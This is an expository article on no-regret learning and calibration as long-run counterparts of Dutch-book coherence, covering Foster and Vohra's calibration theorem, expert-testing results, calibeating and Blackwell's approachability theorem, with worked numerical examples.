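# No-Regret Learning and Calibration as Long-Run Guarantees of Coherence

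## Coherence at a moment and coherence in the long run

No-regret learning and calibration are properties of procedures that repeatedly make decisions or forecasts and learn the outcome each time. Over a long enough run, a no-regret learner earns on average almost as much as it would have earned under the best of a stated set of alternatives. A calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, when the forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time. Game theorists and statisticians have worked on such procedures since the 1950s, and computer scientists later supplied many of the algorithms.

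These procedures interest theorists of rational belief and choice because they offer an alternative to the older, stricter ideal of coherence at every moment. An agent is coherent when nobody can construct a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose it money whatever happens. Few agents are coherent at every moment, but some learning procedures guarantee that an opponent's average winnings shrink to zero as the procedure keeps learning.

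### Sure losses

Bruno de Finetti gave the ideal its standard form in 1937. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) describes his starting point as the price at which a person is equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. If an agent pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it stays dry, exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent spends 1.20 to receive 1 and is certain to lose 0.20. The bettor who sells it the tickets needs no opinion about the weather. The agent also loses for certain if its prices add up to less than 1 and it is willing to sell at them. At 0.40 each, a bettor can buy both tickets for 0.80 and collect 1.

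De Finetti showed that such prices are coherent exactly when they are probabilities, meaning that no price is negative, a certainty costs 1, and the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B when the two exclude each other. Nau and McCardle prove a version that does not require the buying and selling prices to be equal. They treat a gamble as a list of payoffs, one for each way the world might turn out. Either some combination of the agent's acceptable gambles loses money in every case, or there is a probability distribution under which every acceptable gamble has an expected payoff of at least zero.

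In the rain example, the first ticket gives the agent +0.40 if it rains and −0.60 if it stays dry, so its expectation is non-negative only if the chance of rain is at least 0.60. The second ticket reverses these payoffs, so its expectation is non-negative only if the chance of rain is at most 0.40. No probability of rain meets both conditions, and the two gambles together lose 0.20 in either weather. The proof assumes that an agent who accepts each of two gambles also accepts them together, which is reasonable for small stakes and doubtful for large ones.

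An incoherent agent suffers a "sure loss" only if the bets against it are actually placed and settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the agent can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookie, and that a bookie who took the wrong side of each bet would give it a sure gain. Incoherence therefore makes an agent vulnerable, but how much it loses depends on who is there to exploit it.

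The ideal is also extremely demanding. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that a bookie can exploit an agent by knowing just one logical fact that the agent does not. Suppose the agent prices at 0.50 a ticket that pays if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Whether the digit is a 7 is already settled, so one side of that bet is a guaranteed loss. To avoid ever being exposed in this way, an agent would have to know every logical truth.

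Bets placed at different times can also form a Dutch book. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) works through one made of three wagers, the third of which cannot be placed at the same time as the other two. In one branch the agent gains 0.08 on the first and 0.50 on the second but loses 0.60 on the third, for a net loss of 0.02. The net loss is the same in every branch, so it is certain from the start.

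### Losses that only appear over time

Suppose an agent prices rain at 0.90 and dry weather at 0.10 every day, in a town where it rains on half the days. Its prices add up to 1. A bettor sells it the rain ticket each morning. The agent gains 0.10 on a wet day and loses 0.90 on a dry day, so over 100 days with 50 wet ones it gains 5 and loses 45. The bettor wins 40, or 0.40 a day.

Nobody has made a Dutch book against this agent, since it would have finished 10 ahead if it had rained on all 100 days. The prices for all the days are also jointly coherent, because they all follow from a single probability distribution in which each day independently has a 0.90 chance of rain. Coherence requires an agent's prices to be consistent with one another, but it doesn't require them to match the weather. Unlike a Dutch bookie, the bettor needed some idea from the record of which side to take.

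Conversely, an agent can be incoherent every day but lose very little per day in the long run. Suppose its prices for rain and dry weather add up to 1.20 on the first day, 1.10 on the second, and in general 1 + 0.20/t on day t. A bettor who sells it both tickets every morning for a million days makes a total profit of about 2.9, or less than three millionths a day. Someone who cares about how much an opponent can extract will strongly prefer this agent to the first one.

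### The repeated game

Both kinds of agent play a game of T rounds, where T is the horizon. In each round the agent announces a forecast or picks an action, and the environment picks an outcome. Both choices are then revealed, and the agent receives its payoff. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) studies the forecasting version, in which the agent names a probability and the outcome is 0 or 1. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews the version in which the agent picks one of k actions and afterwards learns the payoff each action would have given. In harder variants, the agent learns only the payoff of the action it took.

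Whatever picks the outcomes is called the adversary, even when it is the weather. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, explains that the theory makes no statistical assumptions about the adversary because it can change any pattern as soon as an agent estimates that pattern and acts on the estimate. A guarantee that holds against such an adversary also holds for ordinary weather. An oblivious adversary fixes its whole sequence of outcomes (or payoffs) in advance, while an adaptive adversary may react to the agent's past choices. In the standard protocol, neither sees the agent's current choice before making its own.

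That last rule matters because agents may randomise. Hartline gives a short proof that they must when choosing among actions. If the agent's choice follows a fixed rule, the adversary can predict it and give that action a payoff of 0 and all the others a payoff of 1. The agent then earns nothing over the T rounds, while at least one action goes unchosen in at least half of them and would have earned at least T/2. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin between two actions, the adversary cannot predict its choice, and against payoffs of this type the agent earns about half of the available total.

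An agent can hedge by randomising, but in some problems it can hedge without doing so. In Orabona's introductory game, the agent guesses a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance to the true number. A deterministic rule succeeds in this game even if the adversary sees the guess before choosing the true number, because the agent can hedge by guessing an intermediate number.

### Regret

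Regret is how much more the agent would have earned over the same rounds under the best alternative in a stated class, which the literature calls the comparator class. With the k fixed actions as the class, and $u_t(a)$ for what action a pays in round t, it is

$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent took. If the agent pays losses instead of receiving payoffs, regret is its total loss minus that of the best alternative. Orabona traces the concept to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, who disliked the word as too emotional, and the first procedure with vanishing average regret in a repeated game to James Hannan in 1957.

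The stubborn rain forecaster does badly on this measure. Score its 0.90 by squared distance, and it pays 0.01 on wet days and 0.81 on dry ones, an average of 0.41. A constant forecast of 0.50 would have paid 0.25. Its regret is therefore 0.16 a day, and it comes to 160,000 after a million days. Orabona's rule is to guess the average of all past outcomes, and the proof that it works takes three steps:

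- An agent that could somehow use, each day, the best constant guess for all days up to and including that one would do at least as well as the best single constant for the whole run.
- The real agent uses yesterday's best constant. One new outcome hardly moves an average of t outcomes, so on day t the delay costs it at most 4/t.
- The sum of 4/t over T days is at most 4 + 4 ln T.

After a million days that bound is about 59.

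Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that regret divided by T goes to zero. A procedure that achieves this against every adversary is a no-regret learner. A regret of 1,000 after a million rounds is 0.001 a round, but one figure isn't enough to tell whether the growth is sublinear. After a hundred million rounds, regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ will be 10,000, or 0.0001 a round, while regret that grows like T/1,000 will be 100,000, which is still 0.001 a round.

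The total, in other words, may rise for ever while the average falls. Hartline's review includes a standard algorithm, exponential weights, which picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially in its past payoffs. Its expected regret per round is at most $2h\sqrt{\ln k / T}$, where h is the largest possible payoff. For ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1 this comes to:

| Rounds | Regret per round, at most | Total regret, at most |
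|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 303 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0030 | 3,035 |

"No regret" is therefore a slightly misleading name. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi stresses that regret measures a learning algorithm as it runs on a particular sequence of data, whereas ordinary statistical learning evaluates the fixed model that training produces.

Regret is also harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary, because the formula changes the agent's actions while holding the adversary's behaviour fixed. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example in which the adversary looks only at the agent's first move. If that move was a certain action, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every loss is zero. The agent's regret is zero either way, since all actions have the same loss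 in any given round. Yet an agent that opened with the wrong move would have avoided a total loss of nearly T by opening differently.

An alternative measure, policy regret, compares the agent's performance with what would have happened had it acted differently, including how the adversary would have reacted. No procedure can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. If the adversary remembers only a bounded number of past rounds, a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ converts into a policy regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$. Calibration avoids this problem because it compares forecasts only with outcomes that occurred.

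### Protection that comes in degrees

A set of prices either admits a Dutch book or does not, whereas a long-run guarantee is a bound, tighter or looser, on what a class of opponents can win on average over time. Four parameters determine how much of the protection of coherence a learner can secure.

One difference between coherence at a moment and coherence in the long run is the class of opponents. De Finetti's bookie may use any set of bets, while learning procedures protect only against a limited list of betting strategies. Suppose 500 wet days are followed by 500 dry ones, and a forecaster announces a 0.50 chance of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated over the whole run, and a bettor who sees only the forecast and always takes the same side breaks even. A bettor who also sees yesterday's weather, and bets each morning that today will be the same, wins almost 0.50 a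 day on average.

The example also depends on averaging, the second parameter, since the forecaster was badly off over the first 500 days alone. According to *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026), calibration requires unbiased predictions "only on average across the full sequence". Some guarantees limit the total an opponent can win, which is stronger than limiting the average, because winnings that grow like $\sqrt{T}$ increase without limit even though their average per round tends to zero.

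How fast the average shrinks depends heavily on what is measured. Calibration error is the sum, over all forecast values used, of the gap between the total of the forecasts at that value and the number of events on those rounds. Dai and Fishelson prove that a forecaster can keep the expected calibration error to order $T^{0.6629}$ over $T$ rounds, or roughly 9,500 after a million rounds, ignoring constants. Smooth calibration error, a variant that treats nearby forecast values as nearly the same, can be kept to order $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 by the same calculation. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that no forecaster can improve on that order, whether the adversary is adaptive or oblivious.

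The last parameter is computing time. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan et al., 2024) was the first paper to get below the classical exponent of 2/3, but it proves that a suitable forecaster exists without giving an efficient way to run it. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs on the order of $T^{7/2}\log T$ steps. This is polynomial in $T$, but a million rounds would still take more than $10^{22}$ operations.

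The known mechanisms differ in these four respects. Calibrated forecasting protects against bettors who react only to the announced number, on average over the run, at the rates just given. Many of these procedures rely on Blackwell's approachability theorem (1956), a computationally light tool for steering the average of several payoffs at once towards a target. Defensive forecasting stops a bettor from gaining anything at all, not only on average, provided the bettor's stakes vary continuously with the forecast. Regret minimisation protects against stated alternatives to the agent's own actions, from "always play this action" to the richer substitution rules of swap regret, at rates near $\sqrt{T}$ and with little computation. Bounded inductive rationality applies to choices and puts hypotheses that promise rewards in the place of bettors, but it guarantees no rate. When several no-regret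 learners face each other in a game, the opponent can also be an outsider who bets against all of them together. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) connects this case to a standard notion of equilibrium.

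## Forecasts that stay calibrated on any sequence

The simplest opponent a forecaster can face is a bettor who looks only at the announced probability and takes the same side every time that number comes up. Calibration error, the sum of the gaps between forecasts and events at each forecast value, is the most that such a bettor could have won at one ticket a round. Here are ten days of rain forecasts, with 1 for a wet day:

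| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Grouped by forecast, they give:

| Forecast | Days | Sum of forecasts | Wet days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 |

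The calibration error is 1.4, and the average error is 0.14 a day. A bettor who bought one rain ticket on each 0.5 day and sold one on each 0.8 day would have won 1.0 and 0.4, and no other choice of sides would have won more. In symbols, with $p_t$ for the forecast and $y_t$ for the outcome in round t, the error is

$$\sum_{p} \Big| \sum_{t:\, p_t = p} (y_t - p) \Big|.$$

Ten days are too few to judge a forecaster, but a long record can reveal poor calibration. Foster and Vohra's survey *Calibration* (2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave probabilities of 65 per cent to rosy scenarios, of which 15 per cent came true. The pessimists gave 70 per cent to bleak ones, of which 12 per cent came true.

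The definition only works if forecast values repeat. Suppose a forecaster announces a different number between 0.4 and 0.6 every day. Each group contains a single day, and its forecast differs from the outcome by at least 0.4, even if every announced number is the true probability of rain. The usual remedy is to restrict forecasts to a finite grid, such as multiples of 0.1.

### What a coherent forecaster expects of itself

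A coherent Bayesian forecaster has a single probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather, and each day it announces the probability of rain given everything it has seen so far. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid proved that such a forecaster is certain it will be calibrated in the long run. A rule might select days using any information available the day before, such as "days when the forecast is close to 0.3". If the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster believes with probability 1 that the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will shrink to zero.

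This is because, under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's surprise (the outcome minus the forecast) has an expected value of zero whatever happened before. Betting on the surprises on the chosen days is therefore a fair game, and average winnings in a fair game with bounded stakes tend to zero. The rule for choosing days must not depend on the outcome of the day itself, since it could then pick only dry days.

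The theorem also requires the forecaster to see each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails and considers both equally likely. If it has to forecast a hundred tosses in advance, it gives heads a probability of 0.5 every time, even though it is certain that the frequency of heads will be 0 or 1. After seeing one toss, it would forecast the rest perfectly. According to Kadane and Lichtenstein's *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982), a coherent forecaster without such feedback expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if it regards them as independent.

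Dawid thought the result was destructive for the theory of coherence. If it has rained on only 20 per cent of the many days on which a forecaster said 0.3, the sensible response is to say 0.2 the next time 0.3 comes to mind. But a coherent forecaster has already taken its whole record into account in arriving at 0.3, so it cannot switch to 0.2 without contradicting its own distribution. It must therefore dismiss all evidence that it is miscalibrated, which no realistic forecaster would do. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985 that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another, since each is almost certain that it will be calibrated.

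The conflict would disappear if some prior distribution led to calibrated forecasts on every possible sequence. Dawid doubted that such a prior existed, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none does. Given any prior, suppose the chance of rain is x + 0.5 when the prior's forecast x is at most 0.5, and 1 − x when x is larger. The chance of rain then never equals the forecast. For example, it rains on about 80 per cent of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on about 30 per cent of those with a forecast of 0.7.

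Oakes's function must be discontinuous, because any continuous function from [0, 1] into itself has a fixed point, and a forecaster could announce that point every day and be right.

### Why deterministic forecasts fail

An even simpler adversary defeats every deterministic forecaster, Bayesian or not. It sets the outcome to 1 when the forecast is below 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. It does not need to see the current forecast because it can predict any deterministic choice.

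Take any forecast value p, and let n(p) be the number of rounds in which the forecaster used it.

- If p is below 1/2, the event happened in all n(p) rounds, so the gap is n(p)(1 − p), which is more than n(p)/2.
- If p is 1/2 or more, the event never happened, so the gap is n(p)p, which is at least n(p)/2.

The n(p) add up to T, so the calibration error is at least T/2. A bettor who buys when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells otherwise wins at least half a unit in every round. Grouping the forecasts more coarsely, with all the low ones in one pool and all the high ones in another, leaves the error unchanged because the gaps within each pool have the same sign.

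How much this matters for Bayesians depends on how common such sequences are. The philosopher Gordon Belot argues in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) that they are the norm. Suppose two players take turns extending an endless record of wet and dry days, each adding any finite number of days. On each turn, the second player follows the adversary's rule until the forecaster's average gap, on either the low forecasts or the high ones, reaches 0.25. Whatever the first player does, the gap reaches that level infinitely often, so the forecaster is not calibrated on the final record. Topologists call a set of sequences negligible when the second player can always keep the final record out of it, so the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a negligible set.

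Dawid answered earlier results of this kind by noting that, although some sequences defeat all computable forecasters at once, every computable Bayesian gives these sequences a total probability of zero. This is compatible with Belot's theorem, because a set can be topologically negligible and still have probability 1. For a fair coin, the sequences in which heads and tails balance out in the long run form such a set. Belot's theorem therefore shows that a forecaster's confidence rests on its own prior and gets no independent support from topological size, but it doesn't show that the forecaster is likely to fail.

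### Foster and Vohra's theorem

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster that randomises can stay calibrated without a prior. It can bring its average calibration error as close to zero as it likes, with probability as close to 1 as it likes, on every sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary reacts to its past forecasts. Foster and Vohra circulated the result in 1991 but did not publish it until 1998, because several journals rejected it on the ground that it could not be true.

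Sergiu Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) gives a short proof that he found in 1995. The number of rounds T is fixed, and the forecaster chooses from N evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, so that every probability lies within 1/(2N) of one of them. With N = 10, the values are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including the odds behind any random choices. Before each round, it can calculate the probability of rain given the record so far and announce that probability rounded to the nearest allowed value. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error. Chance adds some error too, because the number of wet days will differ somewhat from the sum of the true probabilities.

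Each round's surprise has an expected value of zero given the past and a variance of at most 1/4. Surprises in different rounds are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. If the forecaster uses a value n times, luck produces an expected gap of at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{n}$. The sum of these gaps is largest when the forecaster uses all N values equally often, T/N times each. Luck therefore adds at most

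$$\frac{1}{T} \cdot N \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}}$$

to the average error. When T is at least N³, this is no more than 1/(2N), and the two sources together come to at most 1/N. With ten values and 1,000 rounds the expected average error is at most 0.10, and with a hundred values and a million rounds it is at most 0.01.

So far the forecaster has needed to know the adversary's strategy. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem removes this assumption for games in which each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If, for every strategy of the adversary, the forecaster has a reply with an expected average error of at most 1/N, then a single randomised strategy guarantees that bound against all of them. This inference is invalid in general. Hart compares it to concluding that, because every child has a mother, someone is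 the mother of all children. It is valid here because the game is finite, with T rounds and, in each round, two possible outcomes and N possible forecasts.

The proof does not identify the strategy. Searching for it would be infeasible even with ten rounds and eleven forecast values, because a deterministic rule assigns a forecast to each of 1,023 possible histories, which gives 11^1023 possible rules. There are workable procedures, including one from Blackwell's approachability theorem that has the same order of error.

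### What the adversary may not see

A forecaster that knows the adversary's strategy does not need to randomise, because it can calculate its reply from the record. By the minimax theorem, some random mixture of these deterministic replies works against every adversary. In practice, the forecaster can make a fresh random draw in each round. The adversary may know the procedure, the record and the odds of today's draw, but it must fix the outcome before seeing the number drawn.

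If it could, it would make the outcome 1 whenever the drawn number was below 1/2, and the error would again be at least T/2. The first step of Hart's proof would also fail, because the odds of rain would depend on the forecaster's announcement and, as in Oakes's example, there might be no number the forecaster could announce that matches them.

The forecaster needs very little randomness. Suppose it tosses a fair coin each day to choose between forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55, and the adversary makes it rain on half the days. Since the adversary can't see the coin, rain follows each forecast about half the time, and the average error is about 0.05 instead of 0.5. If the adversary makes it rain more often, the forecaster can raise both numbers.

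A small error remains as long as the grid is fixed. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, considers a forecaster whose possible forecasts always lie at least Δ apart and an adversary that knows the probabilities used to draw each forecast. On either the high forecasts or the low ones, the adversary can repeatedly push the gap between forecasts and outcomes, averaged over all rounds, to about Δ/4 or more. With a spacing of 0.1, that is about 0.025. For the error to vanish, the grid must therefore become finer as the number of rounds grows. Deterministic forecasts can still pass a weaker test that changes continuously with the forecast.

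### Passing tests without knowing anything

A forecaster can run such a procedure without knowing anything about the weather, so calibration is a poor test of expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe a town where it rains on odd days and stays dry on even ones. One forecaster says 100 per cent on odd days and 0 per cent on even days, while another says 50 per cent every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first forecaster's predictions help people plan for rain.

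A stricter inspector could mark certain days, using only information available beforehand, and compare the forecasts with the outcomes on those days alone. Marking the odd days exposes the second forecaster. Dawid also describes a forecaster that, after seeing r wet days in n, announces (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the overall frequency of rain settles down, this forecaster is calibrated even when wet days come in runs, but an inspector who marks the days after rain will notice the runs.

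No finite list of such rules catches every simple pattern. If the weather repeats two dry days and then two wet days forever, a constant forecast of 0.5 is right on average over all days, over odd days and over even days. But it fails if the inspector checks only the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains.

An ignorant forecaster can pass longer lists of tests too. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) shows how to construct forecasts that pass every test on any countable list of marking rules, whatever the weather does. The list can include every rule that a computer could carry out, but then no computer could calculate the forecasts. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra extended the result to rules that also depend on the forecast itself, such as "even days when the forecast is below 0.5".

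Sandroni then proved a more general theorem, which Foster and Vohra set out in their survey. Suppose an inspector must give a verdict after a fixed number of days and must pass anyone who announces the true probabilities, except with a small probability ε. Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence. For example, with one day to decide and ε = 0.05, anyone can pass by forecasting 0.5. The inspector cannot fail that forecast after either outcome, because that would fail an honest forecaster half the time when the true probability was 0.5.

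Hart's argument also applies to longer tests. A forecaster who knew the odds with which the adversary chose the weather could pass by announcing them, as an honest expert would. By a version of the minimax theorem, the forecaster can therefore also pass without knowing them. Keeping the test secret does not help the inspector, because a random choice among good tests is itself a good test. Wojciech Olszewski's *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) surveys the large literature that followed.

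These results apply when an inspector judges one forecaster alone. Passing the test doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything, but failing it badly, as Tetlock's pundits did, is still a reason for distrust. The results are good news for someone worried about losing bets. Each marking rule is also a betting strategy, in which the bettor buys or sells only on the marked days. Lehrer's forecaster holds the average winnings of every strategy on the list to zero in the long run, and it needs no knowledge of the weather to do it.

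### Adding calibration to expertise

Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by their Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. It is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score, both computed from the actual frequency of rain on the days with each forecast. The calibration score is the average squared distance between the forecasts and these frequencies, and the refinement score is the average squared distance between the frequencies and the outcomes. The refinement score is low when the forecaster has sorted the days so that those with the same forecast turn out alike.

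In the ten-day table, the calibration score is 0.055 and the refinement score 0.147, which add up to the Brier score of 0.202. In the town where it rains every other day, the scores are:

| Forecasts on odd and even days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The third forecaster is badly calibrated but sorts the days perfectly. An ignorant forecaster can drive its calibration score to zero, but not its refinement score. But if rain is as unpredictable as a fair coin, nobody can expect a long-run Brier score below 0.25. An inspector who doesn't know how predictable the weather is therefore learns more from comparing two forecasters than from a single score.

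An expert who switched to one of the calibration procedures would have to ignore what they know about the weather. Foster and Hart show how to avoid this with a method they call "calibeating", which replaces each of the expert's forecasts with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the expert gave that same forecast. If the expert says 0.7 and it has rained on 40 per cent of their previous 0.7 days, the method forecasts 0.4. In the long run, the new forecasts' Brier score is lower than the expert's by at least the expert's calibration score, whatever the weather and however the expert behaves.

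The proof compares the frequency so far with the final frequency, which is known only at the end. The i-th time the expert uses a value, forecasting the frequency so far instead of the final one adds at most 1/i to the total squared error, so n uses add at most 1 + ln n. If the expert uses k values over T days, the new Brier score exceeds the expert's refinement score by at most k(ln T + 1)/T. For eleven values and 10,000 days this is about 0.011. For the forecaster who says 0.75 and 0.25, the method switches to 1.00 and 0.00 after one use of each. For the one who says 0.50 every day, it ends up close to 0.50, because there is no expertise to recover.

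This method is deterministic, so its forecasts may not be calibrated. To be calibrated, a forecaster would have to calibeat itself by announcing a number equal to the frequency of rain on the earlier days when it announced that number. Such a number may not exist, but Foster and Hart prove that a suitable random choice approximately satisfies the condition in expectation. The resulting randomised forecaster is calibrated, and its Brier score is no worse in the long run than the expert's refinement score. Their methods can also calibeat several experts at once.

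The squared distance is one of many proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by announcing the true probability. Foster and Hart (2025) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that calibration under the squared distance carries over to every bounded proper rule, but calibeating does not. They construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which calibeats the other under the squared distance but not under another bounded proper rule. A forecaster can avoid this failure by grouping the days by both the expert's forecast and its own, and calibeating that finer classification.

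## Blackwell's approachability theorem and what it proves

The statistician David Blackwell's approachability theorem supplies the practical procedure that Hart's minimax proof lacks. It covers any repeated decision in which an agent has to keep several running averages under control at once. Calibration and no-regret learning both have this form, because a calibrated forecaster needs a small gap between forecast and observed frequency at every forecast value, and a no-regret learner must not fall behind any of its alternatives.

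### Games that pay in lists of numbers

Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied a repeated game between a player and an adversary, both of whom may randomise. The payoff in each round is a list of d numbers, treated as a point in d-dimensional space. The player has a target set S, which is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes the straight line between any two of its points). S is approachable if the player has a strategy that makes its average payoff converge to S whatever the adversary does.

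*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives an example in which a player and an adversary each name a number between 0 and 1, x and y, and the payoff is the pair (x, y). The target is the diagonal, where x = y. A player that knew y could match it, but no single x equals every possible y. Over many rounds, however, the player can repeat the adversary's previous number. The difference between the sums of their numbers is then the player's first number minus the adversary's last, so after T rounds their averages differ by at most 1/T.

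Von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore fails for lists of numbers in a single round, and Blackwell proved that repetition restores it on average.

Blackwell's condition uses half-spaces, each of which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as a straight line in the plane. The player can force a half-space if some action, possibly randomised, keeps the expected payoff in it whatever the adversary does. Blackwell proved that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when the player can force every half-space that contains it. In the diagonal game, naming 0 forces "x is at most y" and naming 1 forces "x is at least y", but no single number forces both.

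Abernethy and colleagues prove that this half-space condition is equivalent to one that is often easier to check: for every mixture of moves the adversary might use, the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in S. For a given half-space, how far the payoff lies beyond the boundary is a single number. If the player has a good reply to each mixture, the minimax theorem therefore gives one action that keeps this number at or below zero against all of them. Conversely, if some mixture has no such reply, the adversary can play it in every round and keep the average payoff away from S forever.

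The player needs feedback about the adversary's moves. Katz proves in *Infinitely Repeatable Games* that a player who gets none can approach only the sets it could reach by repeating one fixed mixture. Such a player fails in the diagonal game.

### Steering the average

Blackwell's proof is also a procedure. Farina (2023), in *Blackwell Approachability*, sets it out in these steps, which the player repeats in every round:

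1. Compute the average payoff so far, φ.
2. If φ is in S, play anything.
3. Otherwise, find ψ, the point of S closest to φ.
4. Draw the flat boundary through ψ at right angles to the line from φ to ψ. All of S lies on the far side of it from φ.
5. Play the action that forces the half-space on S's side.

To see how fast the average approaches S, let $d_t$ be its distance from S after t rounds, and let g be the payoff in round t + 1. The new average is $(t\varphi_t + g)/(t+1)$, and it is at least as close to S as it is to the old point $\psi_t$. Therefore

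$$(t+1)^2 d_{t+1}^2 \le t^2 d_t^2 + |g-\psi_t|^2 + 2t\,(\varphi_t-\psi_t)\cdot(g-\psi_t).$$

The last term is zero or negative, because the player's action kept g on S's side of the boundary. If Ω is the largest possible distance between a payoff and a point such as $\psi_t$, each round adds at most Ω² to $t^2d_t^2$. After T rounds, $T^2d_T^2$ is at most TΩ², which gives

$$d_T \le \frac{\Omega}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

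The geometry comes from Pythagoras's theorem. A hundred steps of equal length, each at right angles to the line back to the start, end only ten step-lengths from the start.

If the player has to randomise, they can constrain only the expected payoff, so the argument applies to the expected squared distance. Perchet (2013), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences*, shows that the expected distance after n rounds is at most $\sqrt{\kappa/n}$, where κ depends on the size of the payoffs and of the target. The probability that the distance reaches η in round n or later is at most $2\kappa/(\eta^2 n)$. Perchet also notes that the strategy uses only past payoffs, so the player doesn't need to see the adversary's moves.

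### No regret as a target

Blackwell noticed that his theorem yields a no-regret learner. The payoff in each round is a vector with one coordinate per action, equal to what that action would have earned minus what the agent earned. The target is the non-positive orthant, the set of points with no positive coordinate. Regret per round is the largest coordinate of the average payoff, so it can't exceed the average payoff's distance from the target.

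The reply condition clearly holds, since an agent that knew the adversary's odds would choose the best action against them and would expect no regret. The forcing action is also simple. Let $R_i^+$ be the agent's total regret so far against action i, or 0 if that total is negative. The agent plays each action with a probability proportional to its $R_i^+$, a rule known as regret matching. For any payoffs u, with $p_i$ for these probabilities,

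$$\sum_i R_i^+\Big(u(i) - \sum_j p_j u(j)\Big) = \sum_i R_i^+u(i) - \Big(\sum_i R_i^+\Big)\sum_j p_ju(j) = 0.$$

The expected payoff therefore lies exactly on the boundary of the half-space, whatever the adversary chose. Here are three rounds with two actions, A and B, using expected earnings:

| Round | Chance of A, B | A and B pay | Agent earns | Change in regret against A, B | Total regret against A, B |
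|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0.75 | 0 | 0, +0.75 | 0.5, 0.25 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2, +0.4 | 0.3, 0.65 |

In round 3 the agent's regrets are 0.5 against A and 0.25 against B, so it plays A with twice the probability of B. The regret against A falls by 0.2 and the regret against B rises by 0.4. These changes cancel when weighted by 0.5 and 0.25, so the squared distance of the totals from the target grows only by the squared length of the new payoff vector, which is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. The squared distance rises from 0.3125 to 0.5125.

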